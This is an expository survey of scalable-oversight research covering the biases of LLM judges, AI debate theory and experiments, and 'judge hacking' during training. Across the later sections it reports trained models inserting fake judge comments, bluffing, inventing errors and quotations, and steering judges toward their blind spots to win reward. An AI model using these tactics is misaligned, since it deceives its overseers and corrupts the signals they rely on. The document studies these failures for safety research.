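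LLM judges can have the same weaknesses to a greater degree. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares AI models that hold spoken conversations, human judges had a 12.9 per cent bias towards longer answers, while LLM judges had a 17.3 per cent bias. LLM judges can also change their verdicts under pressure. When Wu pressed 13 of them to abandon preferences they had just stated, the median judge did so in 91 per cent of trials. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the value of asking several.

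Even a judge without these habits would have to understand the answers. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that reach the right answer by an invalid shortcut, much as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct 1/4. In one solution, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled a likely compound and checked that its proportion of metal matched, but never worked out the figures for the rival compounds.

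Experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions as sound or as shortcuts, with one expert per solution. The researchers then compared these labels with the majority vote of three leading LLMs, which saw the problem and the solution but not the official answer. No model voted on its own solutions.

The panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had identified, and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 sound solutions. One in five of the solutions it passed contained a shortcut, though the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions. The panel caught 76 per cent of the shortcuts in mathematics, 58 per cent in physics and 44 per cent in chemistry. It flagged 2.2 per cent of solutions to textbook exercises, but 37.4 per cent of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. So shortcuts seem to be most common on the problems that a judge is least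 likely to understand.

Ren and colleagues conclude that judges miss faults in problems beyond their ability, because noticing such a fault often means redoing the scientific work. They base this on reading the cases the judges got wrong. They did not test whether the judges could solve the problems whose faults they missed, so some misses may have had other causes, such as carelessness or a borderline label. Better instructions helped in mathematics, where the judges had often misread the text, but they couldn't supply chemistry knowledge that a judge lacked.

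One of the model's mathematical solutions included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An early version of the LLM judge accepted this claim, but the expert calculated that the number was 23 × 23 × 1,867.

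## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

The LLM judge that accepted 987,643 as a prime number could have caught the mistake with a single division if somebody had told it to try 23. In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to say so. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this method of supervision in 2018. Their game works as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive a question.
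2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about her passport and never heard of the express service, but she can follow each point once a debater makes it. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change her mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because changing her answer counts as admitting defeat.

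The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question. Where it holds, honesty should be the winning strategy for a system that practises against a copy of itself, because the copy can easily refute any false statement.

Neither system has to defend a falsehood, because each chooses its own answer. A system loses if its opponent exposes one flaw, even if the rest of its case stands. Competitive debaters, by contrast, lose credit for every opposing argument they leave unanswered, which rewards making many arguments. When an argument combines many weak clues, the systems must also state how confident they are in each clue, and an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the other system has overstated its confidence in it.

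In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, two programs took turns choosing six pixels to show the judge. One program was honest and the other had to lie, but neither could fake a pixel. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time when the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when the lying program could change its answer as the pixels appeared. With random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time.

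Irving and colleagues also worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may depend on a premise that the judge rejects.

### What a perfect debate could settle

Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count. The judge asks Alice how many are below 500,000. If Alice truthfully says 41,538, she has committed herself to 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. If she raises the first figure to correct the second, the first is wrong. At least one half must have a false count, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then has to split that half in two, Bob again picks a part with a false count, and so on. After 20 rounds they have reached a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

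If Alice had told the truth, Bob could have challenged her at every step and still lost, because every count he challenged would have been right. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. About 333 rounds would be enough to settle a dispute over how many primes have up to 100 digits, though nobody could count them one by one.

Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The table shows how the range of questions a fast judge can settle grows as more people speak.

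| Who speaks | What the judge can settle | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Questions she can answer quickly herself (the class P) | Is 83 × 97 equal to 8,051? |
| Alice, once | Questions whose answers she can check quickly (NP) | Does 8,051 have a factor between 50 and 90? |
| Alice, then Bob | Whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply | Is there a destination that no other beats? |
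| Both in turn, for a number of turns that grows polynomially | All of PSPACE | Can the first player force a win at Go within a set number of moves? |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. In symbols, with q for the question and H for the judge's verdict, Alice is right if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = true

which means that she has a first statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has a further statement x₃, and so on until the judge finds for her. The full tree of possible statements may be far too large for anyone to read, but the debate follows only one path through it. This path can stand for the rest because Bob chose each turning to lead to wherever Alice was weakest. In the same way, an amateur who can't evaluate a single professional move at Go can watch two professionals play and read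 the score at the end.

Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom perfectly played debates give the right answer. The theorem assumes that the judge is designed for that problem and never makes a mistake, and that the players always find the best move, however much computation that takes. Bob has to know which half of the count is false, or Alice's lie survives. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

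*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later relaxed the assumption about the players by designing debates in which the honest side can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. Obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that the honest side can't feasibly find, remain a problem.

### When the truth takes too long to show

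A judge may also stop listening before she has heard all the relevant facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a model in which the world consists of many separate facts and each debater can reveal N of them. The debaters can't lie about a fact, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge knows in advance how likely each combination of facts is and updates correctly on the facts she sees. A debater scores better the closer their answer is to her final belief.

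In this model, honesty is the best strategy if the answer depends on no more than N facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on N + 1 facts, the debate can end in the worst possible error.

Suppose the bridge has ten girders, each as likely to be cracked as sound, and the question is whether all ten are sound. In fact they are. If each engineer may report on only six things, the honest one shows that six girders are sound, while her opponent reports on the paintwork. The council should then give the truth a probability of (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent. (A more suspicious council would wonder why the opponent hadn't produced a cracked girder. The judge in the model ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal.)

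Debate helps less with other questions. If the council wants to know whether the number of cracked girders is odd, reports on nine girders still leave it with a 50 per cent chance of being right. A dishonest engineer can also use up the honest engineer's turns. If he mentions that a lorry hit one of the piers last winter, the honest engineer has to spend a turn showing that a crew repaired it.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much the debaters' scores would change if they spoke in the opposite order. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the scores would change a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

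Order doesn't matter when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because their likelihood ratios multiply. But a short debate can still favour the wrong side. Suppose three facts each multiply the odds that the bridge is unsafe by 4, and ten others each halve them. Starting from even odds, all 13 together give odds of 64 to 1,024, or 1 to 16, that it is unsafe. If each engineer can present only three facts, the council hears all the evidence of danger but only three of the ten facts that suggest safety, and puts the odds that the bridge is unsafe at 64 to 8, or 8 to 1.

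### Experiments with hidden stories

The first experiments on people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories, and supported each argument with up to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the text. They saw the text alone, the text with the quotations, or the text with both the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the quotations but no arguments, and worst with the text alone.

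*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals to the researchers' earlier experiment, in which the writers hadn't seen each other's arguments. Sixteen judges, chosen for their skill, had up to five minutes for each decision. They answered 74.8 per cent of the questions correctly without arguments and 72.2 per cent with arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference.

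Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely and recruited stronger debaters, including twelve from New York University's debating team. Judges were now right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4. Consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

The same study found no benefit when GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, did the arguing. GPT-4 quoted too little of the story, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges of its consultancies were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they often caught it lying.

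In February 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues did find a benefit from AI debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each speech the model wrote 16 drafts, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds and could not exceed 900 words. The table gives judge accuracy in the two studies. The 50 per cent for 2023 is the chance level, because those judges began close to even odds.

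| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help | After consultancy | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | An LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An LLM judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed more than half of the gap for LLM judges. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference.

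Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different persuasive skill. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the skill helped the side with the right answer more. But more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for stories that debaters can quote.

In both studies, judges who picked the wrong side had often heard a poor case for the right one. Michael and colleagues found that in 46 per cent of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. More skilled debaters might have avoided this, but the dishonest side would also have argued more skilfully.

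### Finding evidence or judging it?

These experiments resemble the case of the girder certificates, in which the parties could hide evidence but not forge it. The software marked every genuine quotation, so an honest debater could always produce the passage that a liar had left out. Debate may therefore have helped judges mainly by finding evidence for them, and only a little by helping them weigh arguments. The first study by Parrish and colleagues supports this, since quotations helped and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified quotations a liar could have made up a different story.

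Judges in the 2023 study did better with debaters than with consultants, even though debaters revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8 per cent, so the amount of evidence can't explain the difference. An opponent adds the passage that the other side would rather not show. This is valuable, and many real disputes are decided by a document that one side kept quiet about. But the result doesn't show that a judge can follow a difficult argument when all the evidence is already in front of her.

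Another objection is that consultancy was too easy to beat, because consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. In the 2023 study, judges were right about 60 per cent of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent of the time overall, so they must have been right about 88 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. If consultants argued for the right answer nine times in ten and judges behaved in the same way, the judges would be right about 85 per cent of the time (0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 60), slightly more often than with debate.

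However, a supervisor worries most about the one time in ten when her adviser is wrong, and this consultant would still fool her in 40 per cent of those cases. When Kenton and colleagues let AI advisers choose their own answers, judges believed a lone adviser just as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. With an opponent present, judges accepted the adviser's right answers slightly less often but rejected its wrong ones much more often. If the adviser is usually right, the small loss can outweigh the large gain and reduce overall accuracy, so which arrangement is better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

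A second way to make the comparison fairer is to give the judge two consultants who argue for opposite answers but never reply to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found this "double consultancy" the strongest of the alternatives they compared with debate. Since the judge hears both sides either way, comparing it with debate isolates the effect of letting the two sides respond to each other.

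### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions in 2024. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the experimenters assigned the answers to be argued for. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on the three sets where an article was hidden from the judge, and even there it helped less than giving the judge the article. On the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate helped little or not at all on these, even though the judges included models weaker than the debaters.

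Adding turns or asking the judge to reason step by step made little difference, and stronger debaters raised accuracy only modestly. Kenton and colleagues suspect this was partly because the judges had been trained to answer questions rather than judge arguments.

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal returned to the problem with much stronger models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. One model, the proposer, solved the problem and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

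This design avoids both objections because the judge saw the problem and the full solution, and nobody had to argue for an answer they thought was wrong.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising incorrect ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is right 70 per cent of the time, but her macro-F1 is 41 per cent because she never recognises an incorrect one.

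The critic improved the judge's score in three of the five model pairings. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain with a critic | Judge did her own checking, without critic → with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
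| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With simpler instructions to the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, so the exact figures depend partly on wording.

In all five pairings, the model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage can't explain why the critic helped in three pairings but not in the other two. In the three successes, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when shown only the solution. In the two failures, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

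The judges also used the criticism differently. Suppose a critic says that a program prints the wrong total for a certain list of numbers. One judge might check the claim by working through the program with that list, while another might only weigh the critic's disagreement against the proposer's confidence. The judges in the successful pairings nearly always checked such claims. The gpt-oss judge often stopped checking once there was a critic.

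In the successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. This matters if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because a model rewarded for faulty solutions learns to produce more of them.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals. In the theory, by contrast, each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions. These tasks may not have needed the extra turns, since one failing input is enough to refute a program. On the programming problems, a second proposer who defended its own solution did not work as well as a critic, so the gain there did not come from extra computation alone.

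Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a law. The three successes involved the most capable pairs of models, and the critic's lead and the judge's checking always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. The successes are also less impressive because judges with a critic ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a supervisor could have done nearly as well by accepting the critic's word. A judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but no critic in this experiment was trying to deceive the judge.

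### Judges with opinions, and judges left further behind

Most people who judge a public dispute already favour one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. Participants were more accurate after two AI systems had argued for opposite sides than after a single AI adviser, though sceptics gained less than people with mainstream views. Carro and colleagues (2026) also found that debate helped human judges. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall may be due to chance.

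A debater that defends a wrong answer isn't lying if it believes the answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues asked models for their views on subjective questions, then had them argue for and against those views. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which is encouraging for debate. But when they could choose a side and knew that the judge disagreed with them, they tended to take the judge's side. Their arguments against their own beliefs were also rated higher for quality in direct comparisons.

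Debate will be most useful if it still works when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, including a search for hidden backdoors in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, for a given gap in skill, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

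Debate may be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of models, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better when the models cooperated, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better when the models debated. The stronger judges probably learned something from the debates that only confused the weakest one.

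### Why the results differ

The best explanation for this mixed record is that debate helps when it gives the judge something she lacks and can check.

In the experiments with hidden stories, only the debaters could read the text, and software ensured that their quotations were genuine. Debate helped as long as the debaters quoted the right passages, which GPT-4 often failed to do in 2023. In the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, judges could look at the text themselves and had the quotations even without the arguments, so debate had little to add. On the mathematics and logic questions that Kenton and colleagues used, judges already had all the information, and no software could check whether a step in an argument was valid. Elasky and colleagues measured both what the critic could add and whether the judge checked it, and found gains only where the critic had an advantage over the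 judge and the judge checked the critic's claims.

Another possible explanation is that debate works better with more capable models, since the three successful pairings in 2026 were the most capable. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the gpt-oss judge a far better critic. If the judge still summarised the critic's objections without testing them, the critic's extra skill should help little. If the judge started testing them, its score should rise even though it was no more capable than before.

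A harder test would reward the critic for getting correct solutions rejected. Kenton and colleagues came closest to this when they made one debater defend a wrong answer in front of a judge who could see everything, and the judge then did little better with debate than alone. A judge who works through a program on the input the critic names should be able to dismiss a false objection as easily as confirm a true one. But she may lack the skill to check an objection to a long proof or a medical study.

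## When contestants learn what the judge rewards

Training can reward a critic for misleading the judge. If the critic receives a reward each time the judge rejects a solution, the reward is the same whether the solution was correct or wrong. Over many attempts, the critic can learn which objections persuade the judge.

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Kovařík and Carey warned in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, as it might in software. A judge can be accurate on ordinary arguments and still be fooled almost every time by arguments selected to fool her.

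### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the council wrongly accepts 2 per cent of false arguments. If these errors are random, because members sometimes stop paying attention, a false argument accepted on Monday has only a 2 per cent chance of being accepted again on Tuesday. But if the errors are systematic, because the council never questions a calculation in a certain format, the same argument will work every time.

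Now suppose an engineer who is wrong can rehearse drafts of her argument in front of the council, then use one it accepted at the hearing. If each draft has a 2 per cent chance of exploiting a systematic weakness in the council's judgement, the chance that at least one of n drafts works is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Drafts rehearsed | Chance of fooling the council if its errors are random | Chance if they are systematic |
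| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% |

If the council accepts 95 per cent of correct arguments, its approval of an unrehearsed argument has a likelihood ratio of 95/2, or about 48. The ratio falls to 95/87, or about 1.1, against an engineer with 100 drafts. A test on ordinary arguments wouldn't reveal the problem, because the council still judges those as well as before.

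Contestants can rehearse millions of times before an LLM judge that doesn't remember the earlier attempts, whereas no real council would sit through 100. Averaging several of the judge's verdicts reduces random error but not systematic error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges made systematic errors. The errors can also lean in one direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small LLM judges, the best three made 60 to 65 per cent of their errors by accepting a wrong answer.

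Debate gives contestants a further advantage, because they influence what the judge has to decide. According to Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk by a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris and others which shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. (His partial remedy is a jury, which helps only if the jurors don't share the same biases.)

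A low error rate doesn't stop debaters from steering the judge towards her errors. Suppose a debate could come down to any of a million questions, and the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of them. If the question is picked at random, she will be right 99 times in 100, but a debater who knows one of the 10,000 questions she gets wrong can try to make the debate end on it. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge makes few errors but that nobody knows where they are. He sketches a debate in which Alice defends a statement and Bob, who attacks it, may tamper with some of the judge's answers. If Alice can win despite the tampering, her case probably doesn't depend on a handful of mistaken judgments.

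### Choosing the draft that wins

The engineer's rehearsals have a close equivalent in AI research. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker LLM judge scored the results. This cost about $500 per problem, but it let the researchers calculate what would happen if the model always submitted the draft that the judge liked best out of n. With N drafts in the pool, the draft with rank r (where rank N is the judge's favourite) goes forward with probability

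(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 drafts in the pool and n = 10, 99.9 per cent of chosen drafts come from the half that the judge prefers.

On programming problems, choosing drafts this way made solutions win more often, but fewer of them were correct. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which are similar to but easier than the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Choosing drafts the judge favours is harmless if they really are better, but the judge's scores alone wouldn't show whether they are.

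Adding a critic reversed the damage on the programming problems, where solutions won less often but were correct more often. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles, though it lowered accuracy on mathematical proofs written for a computer to check. Choosing the critic's most effective critique made no detectable difference compared with taking one at random.

The main experiments covered only 28 problems, and the judge had to give its verdict in a single token without reasoning first. Selection also finds only arguments the model would sometimes have written anyway, whereas training can teach it new ones.

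### Training against a judge that doesn't learn

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge replaces the human raters of RLHF.) One Google model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both sides:

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
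2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the verdicts favour her, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the model to earn more in both roles. The judge never changes.

The single-player baseline left out Bob. A third version replaced the judge with the answer key, to show how much the model could learn from perfect verdicts. The researchers used the key only for measurement in the other two versions. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

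To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects.

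Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.74. Now suppose training teaches Alice to write so convincingly that the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.96, while the coefficient falls to 0.20. The judge still gives the correct verdict 72 per cent of the time, but only because most of the answers are right.

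| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's correlation with the truth | Accuracy after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell steadily | Fell |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer | Held up |
| Answer key | 77.3% | (no judge) | Levelled off |

Debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. That is only about 2 percentage points, and it comes from eight runs (three for the baseline, four for debate and one for the answer key). The last column matters more because, without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked. A company that trained against the judge alone would probably carry on until the model was worse.

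In the baseline, Alice learned to write in an authoritative tone, take shortcuts and declare problems flawed. She also added fake comments from the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90 per cent of her answers by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop the same habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

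Hacking may come so easily partly because it works on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model rewarded using the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The difference was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. A weakness in the judge is probably much the same across problems, whereas a method for counting triangles doesn't help with problems about prime numbers.

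The researchers also tried two simpler remedies without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. The model learned to hack this judge even faster, which is a bad sign for RLHF because it often relies on such comparisons. In the other, Alice had to set out her solution in short numbered steps, and her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a critique helped and a rebuttal by Alice helped further. With both, Alice became nearly as accurate as she had with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. But the arguments were poor. Bob bluffed and invented quotations, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

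### When the critic does the hacking

The success of debate depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues let Bob write as much as he liked. The judge favoured length, so his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. They stopped this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracting points for any excess. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

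A word limit has a drawback, since Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. It also doesn't make him honest. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded anything, and he learned to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. He ended up behaving the same way when he was told to attack every solution, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

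Training can also push a contestant towards correct answers. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions were the easier way to win. But when they told Bob to mislead a handicapped judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing him.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with less success. Their model also solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions before a judge weaker than itself. Solutions became more accurate over training, and with the weaker of the two judges tested, they ended up more accurate than without a critic. But when each side had two turns, the judge's verdicts soon started to become less accurate because it rejected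 more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to approve of the solution in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver could improve under a judge that rejected so much correct work because training compared several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts only 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. A correct attempt still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours correct attempts. The solver's improvement depends on this ratio, called the likelihood ratio, which may stay above 1 even if the judge is equally harsh about everything. Such a judge would still be useless for deciding whether to trust a particular solution.

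Wells and colleagues blame two of their rules. The critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution, and it always had the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

Kenton and colleagues offer a different explanation. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve nearly all of its problems, which came from an easier collection, and the researchers had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find. If 95 per cent are correct, an honest critic should win only one time in 20, and a critic can win more often only by raising false objections. In the Google experiment, where fewer solutions were correct, an honest critic could win about one time in four.

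The rules that Wells and colleagues blame can't fully explain the difference, because Bob also spoke last and gained only from rejection in the main Google experiment. Bob too overwhelmed the judge when he could write at any length. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, each turn could run to 768 tokens, several times Bob's limit. So the length of the critiques and the strength of the judge may explain as much of the difference as the difficulty of the problems does, but nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Wells and colleagues also report a single run of each version, and say they put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

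The evidence is also mixed on whether the critic needs to learn at all. Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic did about as well as one whose critiques they had selected to win, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than having none. Both results may be right. Picking the best of ten solutions puts only light pressure on a fixed critic, but a solver that trains against the critic for long enough can learn what it overlooks, as it does with a fixed judge.

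### Does a better judge hold out longer?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to determine whether the trouble came from the gap between the model and its judge or from the judge's own mistakes. If the gap was the cause, supervisors could avoid the trouble by keeping it small. Otherwise, they would need a better judge whatever the model's size. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on school arithmetic problems. Several judges supplied the reward, and there was no critic.

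The table shows how the smaller model's answers to new problems changed after 150 steps of training. The second column gives the judge's skill before training, measured as the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Judge's skill at the start | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
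| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

Even the best of these judges made striking mistakes. For example, it accepted a solution from the larger model in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, better judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. In one pairing, the model reached the chosen level of hacking after about 26 steps, compared with 90 in another, even though its judge was further ahead of it. This counts against the judge's lead as the explanation for the speed of hacking, but Wang points out that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

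Nearly all his judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, and the one smaller judge solved problems about as well as its model did. We can therefore learn little from his results about judges far less capable than their models, the case that worries people who want to supervise very capable systems. Kenton and colleagues did find faster hacking when they handicapped their judge, but the handicap both made the judge worse and widened the gap between it and the model, so either change could explain the result.

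Training on the answer key didn't detectably improve the smaller model either, so the judges don't fully explain its failure to learn. They probably do explain its decline, since it finished at 32 per cent when trained on the answer key.

### Detective stories before human judges

People have systematic weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four of them at Brown University: anchoring on first impressions, preferring longer arguments, overlooking faulty logic and respecting technical language. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one LLM accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions in which one side used a style meant to exploit one of the four weaknesses, for a total of 68 debates.

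Each of 369 participants read one debate without seeing the original story and chose a culprit. They earned a bonus of 50 cents for choosing correctly. Let α be the log-odds that people choose the first speaker in a plain debate, and β the amount a style adds when the first speaker uses it and subtracts when the second speaker does. The average shift towards the side with the style is

Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

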